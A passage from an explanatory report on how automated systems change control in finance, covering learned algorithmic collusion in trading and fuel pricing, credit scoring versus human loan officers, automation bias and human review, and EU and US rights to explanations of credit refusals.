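Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) ran a similar experiment in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, using simulated traders who have some information about an asset's value. Such traders collude by trading less aggressively on that information than they would if they were competing.

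Suppose two programs know that a share priced at $10 is worth $11, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price they both pay by 10 cents. If they compete, each buys about 3,300 shares, the price rises to about $10.66, and each makes about $1,100. If each stops at 2,500, the price rises only to $10.50 and each makes $1,250. The people who sold to them get less, and the market price stays further from the share's true value. But a program that bought 3,750 while its rival stopped at 2,500 would make about $1,400, so something must keep each program from buying more.

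Dou and colleagues found two ways that competing trading programs can produce an outcome nobody chose. In the first, the programs punish any program that stops holding back. Each trades with restraint as long as the price behaves as expected, and trades aggressively for a while if the price moves too far, since that suggests that another program has broken the pattern. This works only if random orders from other investors don't hide the break, and if enough investors trade without regard to new information.

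The other is a shared flaw in how the programs learn. A program may try buying heavily, lose money because of an unlucky price movement, and abandon the strategy without learning that it was sound. If all the programs learn this way, they all become too cautious, and each profits from the others' caution. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how markets work, notes that this "artificial stupidity" persists even in efficient markets, where punishment doesn't arise.

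Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means having a secret agreement, so it can't happen without agreement or intent. This is partly a dispute about what the word means. Calvano and colleagues, like many economists, define collusion by the rewards and punishments that sustain it, whether or not anyone agreed to them, but even their definition doesn't cover shared caution.

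The distinction affects how long the high profits might last. If the programs are merely too cautious, a firm with a better program could trade more heavily and take the extra $150 in the example. If they punish heavier trading, that firm would soon lose more than it gained. High profits that depend on shared caution are therefore unlikely to last unless most firms use programs with the same flaw. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* raises this concern about trading agents built on large language models, since agents running on the same model may make the same mistakes. Dou and colleagues' traders were much simpler learners, so their results don't show whether language models would hold back in the same way.

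### Are the simulations realistic?

Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle into stable behavior in a typical setting. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years to complete that many rounds. A trading program that acted once a second would need about 36 trading days, but markets would change in that time, and few firms would tolerate weeks of random trades.

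Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a newer, faster learning method in a similar two-firm market and found that programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds. But only 36% of the simulations produced punishments strong enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable. Faster learning therefore answers part of the objection, but the collusion is less reliable.

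Another objection is that the simulated rivals are too similar. Calvano and colleagues varied the firms' costs, and the programs still reached 71% on the profit scale when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, compared with 85% when costs were equal. The figure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. However, all the firms used the same learning method. Collusion would probably be harder to develop in a stock market in which dozens of firms run programs of different designs.

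### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from petrol stations, which set prices in a much simpler market than a stock exchange. Pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, the researchers used decisions by brands' headquarters to predict which stations would adopt.

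In an early working paper, Assad and the same coauthors estimated that the software raised margins (price minus costs) by 9% at stations with competitors. Margins didn't rise at stations with a local monopoly. This suggests the software did more than help stations judge what drivers would pay, since a monopolist would have benefited from that too.

In areas with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same when one station adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did. A station that had been earning 8 cents a liter would then earn a little over 10. One would expect this pattern if the programs had learned not to undercut each other.

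The German evidence isn't proof, because the researchers inferred the adoption dates and couldn't look inside the software. The software's sellers might also have helped raise prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses "hub-and-spoke" collusion, in which competitors coordinate through a shared supplier. If that happened in Germany, somebody may have chosen the higher prices.

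### Can competition law reach a cartel that nobody agreed to?

Competition law generally forbids firms to agree on prices but allows them to watch and respond to one another, so it generally doesn't cover collusion that programs learn without an agreement. Calvano and colleagues write that such collusion "would defy current antitrust policy", which typically targets explicit agreements. Knowledge at Wharton quotes a similar warning about financial markets from Dou and colleagues, who say AI traders can collude without the explicit coordination that breaks antitrust rules. The US ban on spoofing doesn't cover this collusion either, because the ban depends on a trader's intent to cancel orders.

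Authorities can act when competitors share information through the same software. In November 2025 the US Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department had accused the company of using competing landlords' confidential data to align their rents, and the settlement would restrict its use of such data. But a case like this wouldn't cover two firms whose separate programs use only public prices.

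A ban on pricing programs would close the gap but might also do harm. Fisher (2025), an antitrust lawyer, sets out the arguments in defense of the programs. Some evidence suggests that they make rents respond faster to the market, which can mean lower rents in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts also give members of a cartel more reason to undercut it when they expect high demand.

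A firm whose program has learned to collude could retrain it, but has little reason to, since the program is making money. Once its managers know why prices are high, they are choosing to keep them high, even if they didn't choose those prices at first.

Regulators could test for learned collusion as Calvano and colleagues did, by forcing a price cut and watching the response, which they couldn't do with a human cartel. An honest competitor might also match a price cut, so regulators would have to look for behavior that matching doesn't explain. In Calvano's simulations, for example, a small cut led both programs to drop their prices further before returning to the old level. Regulators would also need to test competitors' programs together, because each program's strategy in the simulations depended on the rival it had learned against.

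## How much of the lending decision has passed from loan officers to scores?

Software now decides many applications for car loans and small personal loans without human judgment, while people still decide nearly all larger loans to businesses. In the best direct comparison, a program chose and priced car loans more profitably than the lender's staff. But reliance on scores has changed how carefully lenders check borrowers. A bad loan can take years to go wrong, so lenders have far more time than trading firms to notice that a program is making mistakes, but they usually don't find out when they have refused someone who would have repaid.

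### How a lender builds and uses a score

The lender starts with loans it made in the past. For each one, it records what it knew about the borrower at the time and whether the borrower later repaid or defaulted, meaning stopped paying. It then fits a logistic model to these records:

ln(odds of repayment) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

The odds are the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each *x* is a fact about the borrower, and each *b* is the weight that best fits the past loans.

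Lenders usually convert the weights into points, which are easier to add up. Suppose a lender sets 600 points to mean odds of 20 to 1, with every 20 extra points doubling the odds. It then multiplies each weight by 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 28.9. If borrowers with no late payments have four times the odds of similar borrowers with several, the weight is ln 4, or about 1.39, which becomes 40 points.

Here is a simplified scorecard for one applicant. Everyone starts with 500 points.

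| Fact | Points available | This applicant | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | None: 40; one: 15; more: 0 | One | 15 |
| Share of credit card limits in use | Under 30%: 30; 30–70%: 20; more: 0 | 45% | 20 |
| Age of oldest account | Over 10 years: 25; 3–10 years: 10; less: 0 | 6 years | 10 |
| Credit applications in the past six months | None: 15; one or two: 5; more: 0 | None | 15 |
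| Debt payments as a share of income | Under 20%: 30; 20–40%: 20; more: 0 | 30% | 20 |

The total is 580, which means odds of 10 to 1 against default, or about a 9% chance of default. Without the late payment, the applicant would have scored 605, with an estimated chance of default of about 4%.

If the lender earns $600 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default, it breaks even at odds of 10 to 1, exactly the odds that this applicant's score represents. Few lenders would treat a score as accurate to a single point, so this one might approve everyone with 600 or more, refuse everyone below 560, and have an employee review the applicants in between. It could also charge riskier borrowers more. If a higher interest rate raised its earnings to $1,200 on each repaid loan, it would break even at 5 to 1, or 560 points, as long as the larger payments didn't cause more defaults.

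*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes American car lenders working in much this way. A lender's software collects the applicant's credit report and score, often adds a score of the lender's own, and sorts applicants into price tiers. It approves some applications, rejects others and sends the rest to a credit analyst, who doesn't see everything behind the software's recommendation but can use information the software lacks. For example, an analyst may notice that an old bankruptcy is still lowering the score of someone whose finances have recovered, or ask for proof of an income that seems too high for the applicant's job.

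### What machine learning changes

A simple scorecard takes off the same number of points for a late payment for every borrower. A machine learning model can give a late payment more weight when the borrower is already deep in debt, and it can fit relationships that rise slowly and then steeply. This often improves the predictions, but nobody can check the resulting score by adding up points, as they can with a scorecard.

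Better predictions don't help every borrower. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares traditional default models with machine learning, using data on American mortgages. Slides about the study by Fuster and colleagues show how a more flexible model can hurt one group without using any information about group membership. Suppose the risk of default follows a curve that gets steeper as debt rises. A straight-line model will overestimate the risk for people with middling debts and underestimate it for people with the smallest and largest debts. A model that fits the curve corrects both errors, so people in the middle gain and people at the ends lose. A group with more of its members at the ends does worse on average.

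A flexible model can also work out a characteristic that the lender has left out, such as race, from a combination of other facts. Whatever the mechanism, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues estimate that Black and Hispanic borrowers would be less likely than others to gain from machine learning. They expect lenders to approve more people in every group but think average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. These results are estimates of what would happen if lenders switched models and don't come from lenders that have switched.

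### How many lending decisions are automatic

The most recent surveys count firms rather than decisions, so they give only a rough idea of how many lending decisions software makes. In 2025 the European Central Bank held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that the models supported human decisions except on small loans to individuals, which banks often automated. None of the banks used generative AI for scoring, and none let a model keep learning once it was in use, so their staff still decide when a model changes.

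Lending to small businesses is less automated. A US survey with data from 2022, FDIC's *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024), found that 46% of large banks and 9% of small ones used a scoring model to automate at least some of this lending, leaving aside credit cards. Automatic approval was rarer, and even large banks mostly confined it to small loans:

| Size of loan | Large banks that would approve it automatically |
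|---|---|
| $25,000 | 28% |
| $250,000 | 11% |
| $1 million or more | 1% |

For most or all of their small loans, 81% of small banks considered the loan officer's own assessment, compared with 44% of large banks.

Car lenders differ widely in how much they automate loan decisions. Khoei lists several that relied almost entirely on automated decisions, including Capital One and Ford Credit, and others that combined software with staff, such as Toyota's and Honda's lending arms. Nissan's lending arm still decided more than half of its loans by hand, and Fifth Third Bank used only people. These shares barely changed between 2018 and 2022. Competition had not forced the slower adopters in this market to catch up within those five years, although Kulveit and colleagues expect it to force firms to replace people.

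The newest figures come from a survey that the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI. Of the 105 that answered detailed questions, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within the next year for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes. The figures on agents leave out decisions made with ordinary scorecards, such as a bank's automatic refusal of everyone who scores below 560. They are therefore good evidence that firms are cautious about the next stage of automation, but weaker evidence that people still make most lending decisions.

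### Machine against human underwriters

Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, studied a large car lender that adopted automated scoring. They estimated that its profits rose by about $1,000 per loan, about half from screening out risky borrowers and half from offering more generous loans to safer ones. But the lender might have changed in other ways at the same time, so this before-and-after comparison is less certain than an experiment.

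Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, analyzed an experiment in which a large American car lender, from 2013, randomly assigned each application to either a program or a human underwriter. The program made the whole decision alone, including the loan's price. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans, mostly to people with poor credit.

| | Human underwriters | Program |
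|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of the money invested | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| Share of loans that defaulted | 23.5% | 21.9% |

The program therefore earned about 10% more, with about 7% fewer defaults. The published version of the study, *Rise of the Machines* (2024), adds that people and program did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The program's lead came from riskier, more complicated ones. People's results got much worse as loans became harder to assess, while the program's stayed fairly steady.

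Some of the program's advantage came from having no commission to earn. The lender had to outbid competitors for each loan, and its human underwriters earned commission, so they had a reason to offer attractive terms. The lender restricted risky loans worth more than 125% of the car's value, and the underwriters approved an unusual number of risky loans just under that limit. Among loans just under the limit, the program's were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years than the underwriters'. The lender might have gained part of this advantage by paying its staff differently.

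The program did better for the lender, and its borrowers defaulted less but paid interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on average. The program and the staff made roughly equal numbers of loans, so the program evidently didn't do better by turning far more people away. It may have turned away different people, but Jansen and colleagues had no data on unsuccessful applications.

### How automated lending fared in the pandemic

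The program's results came mostly from a stable economy. Khoei tested what happened when COVID-19 made past data a poor guide, using nearly 180,000 loans by the lending arms of Nissan and Volkswagen. These lenders became abruptly more likely to leave a decision to software at certain credit scores, such as 720 for Nissan's. Borrowers just above and just below such a score are much alike, so a difference in their default rates can reveal the effect of automation.

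Before the pandemic, there was no significant difference in default rates between automated and human-underwritten loans. Afterward, Khoei estimates, automation made a loan 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within one year and 14.3 points more likely within three. Human underwriters had responded to the crisis by making smaller, shorter loans, and they could consider layoffs in the applicant's industry.

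The second estimate looks too large, since only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing one of the score thresholds changed the chance of automation by about 5.5 percentage points in the pandemic period, so the method multiplies a difference of roughly 0.8 points in defaults, and any error in it, by about 18. The finding that automated loans did worse is more credible than the size of the gap. A separate comparison supports that finding, since loans from lenders that relied entirely on software also deteriorated relative to loans from lenders that used both software and people.

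During the pandemic, lenders that still had underwriters sent them only slightly more applications, because the existing staff had little spare time and hiring more was slow and expensive. Keeping underwriters let these lenders return some decisions to people, but not many at once. A fully automated lender would have had to recruit its first underwriters during the crisis.

### What lenders did above a score of 620

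A credit score can become less accurate because the economy changes or because of how lenders respond to the score. The best-known evidence comes from American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis and concerns FICO, the most widely used American credit score, which runs from 300 to 850. According to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders, released research in the 1990s linking about half of all defaults to borrowers with scores below 620. The industry came to treat 620 as a dividing line, although someone with 621 is hardly a safer borrower than someone with 619.

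*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) used this line to study subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit. Lenders sold many of these for securitization, in which a company pools loans and sells investors a claim on the payments. Loans to borrowers just above a credit score of 620 were easier to sell. If lenders had checked all applicants equally carefully, these loans should have defaulted very slightly less often than those just below the line. Instead, among loans made with little proof of income, those just above 620 defaulted around 10% to 25% more often. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders checked borrowers' ability to repay less carefully when they expected to sell the loan.

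Bubb and Kaufman (2011) dispute this explanation. They argue that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had advised lenders to use the score in deciding how closely to examine an application. A lender that examined applicants scoring 619 closely and those scoring 621 only lightly would see defaults jump at 620 even if it kept every loan. In their main sample, defaults did jump at 620, but the share of loans that lenders sold did not. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, replied with a narrower claim. They found the effect in subprime loans with little documentation, and linked it to how many of these loans lenders could sell and how quickly.

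Keys and colleagues agree with Bubb and Kaufman that lenders checked borrowers with credit scores above 620 less carefully, but the two groups disagree about whether the prospect of selling the loans was the reason. Bubb and Kaufman attribute the change to loan buyers' guidelines, while Keys and colleagues attribute it to investors' demand for loans. In both accounts, lenders relied on a score that summarized part of the evidence instead of gathering the rest.

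### Why default models failed

The default rate among applicants with a given score can change when lenders stop gathering other information about them. Suppose half the applicants with the same score have secure jobs and a 4% chance of default, while the other half are about to lose their jobs and have a 16% chance. A loan officer who phones employers lends only to the first half, so 4% of the recorded borrowers with this score default. If the lender then stops phoning and lends to everyone, the default rate rises to 10%, but a model trained on the old records will still predict 4%.

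Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, found that from 1997 to 2006 lenders increasingly set interest rates on securitized subprime mortgages using only the facts reported to investors, such as the borrower's credit score. As lenders sold more of their loans, they had more reason to make loans that looked good on those facts, even if other information counted against the borrower. Default models fitted to the early years then underestimated later defaults, especially among borrowers for whom the missing information mattered most.

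Securitization can't be the only cause of such failures, because default models have also failed when private securitization hardly existed. After 2007, falling house prices caused defaults too. But much as when publishers adapted to Facebook's ranking weights, a measure that had worked well became less reliable once people had a reason to satisfy it.

By the four tests of control, this was mainly a failure to keep the parts' goals aligned. Investors wanted loans that borrowers would repay, while lenders that sold their loans wanted loans that investors would buy. Each could change its own rules at any time, but the mismatch took years to show up as defaults.

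### Why a refused applicant can't prove the score wrong

A lender eventually sees defaults on the bad loans it approves, but it doesn't find out which of the people it refused would have repaid. On the scorecard above, applicants just below 560 have an estimated 17% or so chance of default. If the true figure were only 5%, the lender would still turn them all away. Its records would then contain no loans that could reveal the mistake, and a new model trained on those records couldn't correct it.

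Loans that staff approved despite a low score don't solve the problem. Staff probably chose those borrowers because they had something in their favor, such as large savings, so they may be much safer than others with the same score. A model trained on these loans without data on savings could make the opposite mistake and underestimate the risk of lending to low scorers.

The most direct remedy is to lend to some people below the cutoff, chosen at random. Suppose the lender gains $600 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default. If the score were right, 100 such loans would lose about $52,000. If the true default rate were 5%, they would earn $27,000 and reveal a group of good customers. A lender can also check whether people it refused went on to repay loans from competitors, but this provides no information about people whom every lender refused.

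Loan officers didn't see what became of the people they refused either. But officers disagreed with one another, so someone refused by one could try another and, by repaying, show that the first had been wrong. This happens less often if most lenders use the same score with similar cutoffs. The refused person also loses a chance to build the repayment record that would raise their score. The FDIC warns that large banks' automated models could restrict credit for small business owners with no credit history, but only if the models replace traditional lending instead of adding to it.

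A lender can lower its credit score cutoff in an afternoon, but to learn whether it should, it has to make loans to applicants who score below the current cutoff. This weakens its control over score-based lending.

### Who holds the power that loan officers lost?

Loan officers had misused some of the power they lost. The clustering of risky loans just under the 125% limit suggests that commission influenced some decisions. On the more serious charge of discrimination, Khoei cites research by Howell and colleagues (2024) on the Paycheck Protection Program, a pandemic scheme in which the US government guaranteed loans to small businesses. After banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms. The banks bore no credit risk on these loans, so differences in the risk of default can't easily explain why they had lent less to those firms before. Scoring removes the individual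 officer's prejudice by applying the same rule to everyone. But it can still reproduce unfairness in the records used to build it, and a lender that uses an unfair rule applies it to every applicant.

Bank managers most obviously gained power from loan officers, because they choose the cutoff, the width of the gray zone and the prices. This shift began before full automation. The human underwriters in the car-loan experiment already followed guidelines on how to weigh factors such as income and credit score, according to an appendix by Jansen and colleagues.

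Companies that make scores hold another share of the decision. Bhide (2017) argues that a lender using a generic score, one built for many lenders, in effect outsources its screening. Such a lender can choose its cutoff but not which facts count or how much. Under guidance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, examiners need no further information about the scoring system when a lender uses a generic score. A lender that builds its own model can face more questions, for example about variables closely related to race or sex. This difference may encourage lenders to buy a score and so leave more of the decision to its maker.

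Loan buyers have great influence in the mortgage market. Fannie Mae's software, Desktop Underwriter, classifies an application as either "Accept", which means the loan meets the company's requirements, or "Caution", which means a person must review it. A lender can make a loan that Fannie Mae won't buy, but must then keep it or find another buyer.

Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025), issued on 5 November 2025, removed Desktop Underwriter's minimum credit score of 620. For loan files created from 16 November, the software relies instead on its own analysis of risk factors, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025). One company thus changed a rule for lenders across the country with 11 days' notice, so people clearly still direct this system. The old minimum was public, though, so an applicant with a score of 610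 knew what was wrong. The new standard is part of a model, as the blue checkmark's effect on X now is, and applicants may find it harder to learn why the software turned them down, even where the law entitles them to reasons.

Most of the loan officers' power has therefore passed to identifiable organizations. The exception is the power to discover that a lender is refusing people who would have repaid. An officer could sometimes discover this by taking a chance on someone with a poor record. An automated lender can do so only if its managers deliberately fund loans to applicants whose scores are too low for approval.

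## Does a human reviewer or a right to an explanation restore control?

A human reviewer can restore some control over automated decisions, mainly when the reviewer has information the system lacks and is allowed to act on it. Reviewers who have only the data the system used often accept its mistakes. Borrowers who are refused credit in the European Union and the United States have legal ways to learn the reasons, and EU law restricts decisions made without human involvement. These rights help people find errors in their own records, but give them little say over how a lender scores applicants in general.

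### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, leads people to miss problems that a system fails to flag and to follow its bad advice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A bank employee might miss a forged payslip because the software didn't flag it, or reject a sound applicant because the software recommended rejection.

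In a randomized experiment, 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. People who thought well of AI also corrected fewer mistakes. A lender that lets staff confirm a recommendation with one click but makes them justify every change in writing is therefore likely to increase automation bias.

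Trained people can still be misled by automated advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews some of the older evidence. In flight experiments by Skitka and colleagues in 1999, crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. In research from 2020, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Green and Chen showed people the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score anchored on it, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions grew.

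Researchers disagree about how well such results carry over to a bank. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where workers earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of bias or none. Much of the measured bias may therefore come from participants who had no reason to check carefully.

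The laboratory studies probably exaggerate how often loan officers defer to a score, because loan officers are experts doing their own work. But an expert in a hurry can behave much like a bored study volunteer. The Citigroup trader, for example, dismissed a long list of warnings without reading them.

### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many governments require a person to oversee their algorithms. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some forbid fully automated decisions, some give an official the final say, and others require the official's involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee an algorithm effectively, and that the evidence suggests they often can't. People are poor judges of an algorithm's advice and may follow wrong advice or override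 correct advice.

Some of the policies let the affected person ask for a human review. This helps only people who know that a program made the decision and are willing to challenge it. Even then, the reviewer may start from the same score that led to the refusal.

Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. An agency can more easily justify buying a faulty algorithm if it can point to an official who checks the results. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the software's maker can blame that official. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

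The "tracing" principle in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* helps to show who deserves the blame. It requires that people be able to trace a system's behavior to someone who understood it and could influence it. The manager who chose the model and its cut-off score fits that description much better than an employee who has three minutes per file and has never seen how the model works.

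Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. This moves the burden of proof from the reviewer to the institution.

The argument concerns governments, and private lenders have somewhat different incentives. A lender loses money when its reviewers approve bad loans, so it has a reason to check whether their reviews work. It has less reason to check whether they wrongly refuse people, since it rarely sees the cost.

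### An experiment that let lenders adjust the score

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested whether human judgment adds anything to a machine's score. They studied lenders that supply goods to other businesses and let them pay later. These lenders averaged more than 7,000 customers each, so they relied on a credit information company, Credit2B. Its neural network scored every customer from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit. Most of the lenders used this recommendation in their loan approval paperwork, and many limited how far their staff could depart from it.

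On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of 428 lenders a slider that could raise or lower the recommended limit. Staff were instructed to use it to add their "expertise and private information". The other lenders still saw a fixed number, and neither group knew about the experiment.

Suppose the model recommended a limit of $50,000 for a customer that had just won a large order. An employee who knew about the order could move the slider to $70,000. Moving the slider changed the figure in the credit report itself, so the employee could depart from the model's recommendation and still follow the firm's approval procedure.

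Lenders with the slider did depart from the model more. The gap between what they lent and what the model recommended grew by 18% more than in the control group. Their total lending stayed about the same, but they moved it between customers, making many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases.

Over the next two months, the share of their lending that became overdue fell by 13% more than the control group's. Their customers' average credit score from another agency, Experian, rose by two or three points more on a 100-point scale than the control group's customers' did.

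Almost all of the benefit came from private companies that had no social media accounts. Lenders without the slider did just as well with companies listed on the stock market and with private ones that had social media accounts. Costello and colleagues conclude that human judgment helps most when little public information exists about a customer. The lenders' notes fit this explanation. In one, a lender recorded a customer's promise to pay eventually, because "you were cool enough to give us 45 day terms". Lenders were also more likely to have written notes about the customers whose limits they later changed most.

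Judgment made results worse for customers that several lenders were competing for. Their payments deteriorated compared with the control group's, perhaps because staff offered generous limits to win sales. Orders did rise by 68% more for lenders with the slider, but such a large increase over two months is hard to take at face value, especially as the figure relies partly on customers' own projections.

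The experiment was short and covered only one kind of credit. It compared people with more and less freedom to depart from a model, so it doesn't show how the model would have done alone. Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board, and the researchers hadn't registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare. The random assignment still makes the overall improvement good evidence that some freedom to depart from a score can help a lender.

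This is more compatible with Green's view than it might seem. Green doubts that people can judge whether an algorithm's advice is right. Lenders using the slider didn't have to do that, because they could improve on the model by adding a fact it had never received.

### What a reviewer needs

Human review seems to work when the reviewer has information the model lacks, enough time, the authority to reject the model's recommendation, and feedback on mistakes, but few reviewers have all four.

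The evidence for human review is strongest where reviewers add information. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they used more "soft" information, which is hard to record as a number, such as an impression of how well an owner runs a shop. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's, as can happen when officers earn commission.

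Authority may matter as much. Costello and colleagues assume that lenders in both groups had the same private information on average, so the slider's effect came from letting lenders use it. Encouragement can also help. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question an AI's recommendations instead of accepting them, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

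Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule". An employee who must clear 160 files in an eight-hour day has three minutes for each, which is enough to read the score and a summary but not to telephone an employer. So even if a bank gives its staff full authority to overrule the score, they may almost never use it.

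How quickly a lender learns of its mistakes depends on the type of loan. A supplier that sells on 45-day terms learns within weeks whether a generous credit limit was a mistake, while a car lender may wait years. Neither usually finds out which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

All these conditions help the lender make better decisions by its own standards, but they don't ensure that a reviewer will help the applicant. Staff with the slider could use private information they had heard to cut a customer's limit as well as raise it, and the customer had no way to respond to that information.

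### The EU's ban and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats this right as a ban that applies even if the person never objects. A company can still automate a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene.

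The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) rejected the argument that credit agencies fall outside the ban because they produce scores and leave the decision to the bank. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

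OQ could not get a full answer from either company. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said it had not made a decision. The lender had made the decision, but lenders generally don't know how an agency calculates its scores. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, neither company would have to explain the score behind it.

The Court closed this gap by ruling that the score itself is an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court handling OQ's case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer a loan. Producing such a score is therefore forbidden unless one of the exceptions applies. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law provides a valid exception.

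Legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) shows that the ruling depends on how lenders use scores. It was unclear whether a score alone could count as a decision, and the Court relied on the German court's account of how banks use it. A score that a bank weighs equally with interviews and bank statements might not be covered.

Something close to the override rate thus has legal consequences. A bank can't turn a score into a human decision by having an employee sign every refusal if that employee almost never departs from the score. This answers one of the main objections to rules against "solely" automated decisions, that a company can get around them by adding a person who does nothing. But a court would need to know how often staff depart from the score, and the bank holds those records.

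### What counts as an explanation

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court set out what this means in a case about a mobile phone contract in Austria that would have cost €10 a month. The operator turned the customer down because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had rated her credit as insufficient.

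An Austrian court ruled, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by failing to explain its assessment of a woman's credit. The court responsible for enforcing that decision didn't know what the company had to tell her, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In February 2025 the CJEU answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

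The Court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Suppose the lender in the scorecard example refuses everyone below 600. It could tell the applicant, who scored 580, that without the late payment they would have scored 605 and got the loan. It could also say that they would have reached exactly 600 by using less than 30% of their credit card limits and spending less than 20% of their income on debt.

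Both statements are true, but they are useful for different reasons. The applicant can pay down their cards and debts, but they can't undo a late payment, only challenge it if it never happened. A company that gave only one statement could mislead the applicant about what to do next without lying. With a machine learning model, many more statements are possible, because the effect of each fact can depend on all the others.

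Dun & Bradstreet had given the customer information that suggested her credit was good, although the operator had refused her for bad credit. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that Dun & Bradstreet must account for any discrepancy between the result it reported to her and the one it produced. A company therefore can't comply with the law by describing a procedure it didn't follow.

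Companies can no longer refuse an explanation simply by citing trade secrets. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law can't rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. In 2018, by contrast, SCHUFA decided for itself what to withhold.

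An explanation helps people observe and correct a decision, which is one of the four tests of control, but it doesn't let them reset the goal. The applicant with 580 points may learn that a late payment takes off 25 points, but the lender still decides whether late payments should lower the score.

### Notices of refusal in the United States

American law doesn't generally forbid lenders to automate decisions, but it requires them to give reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, the notice must either state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant didn't reach the required score isn't specific enough.

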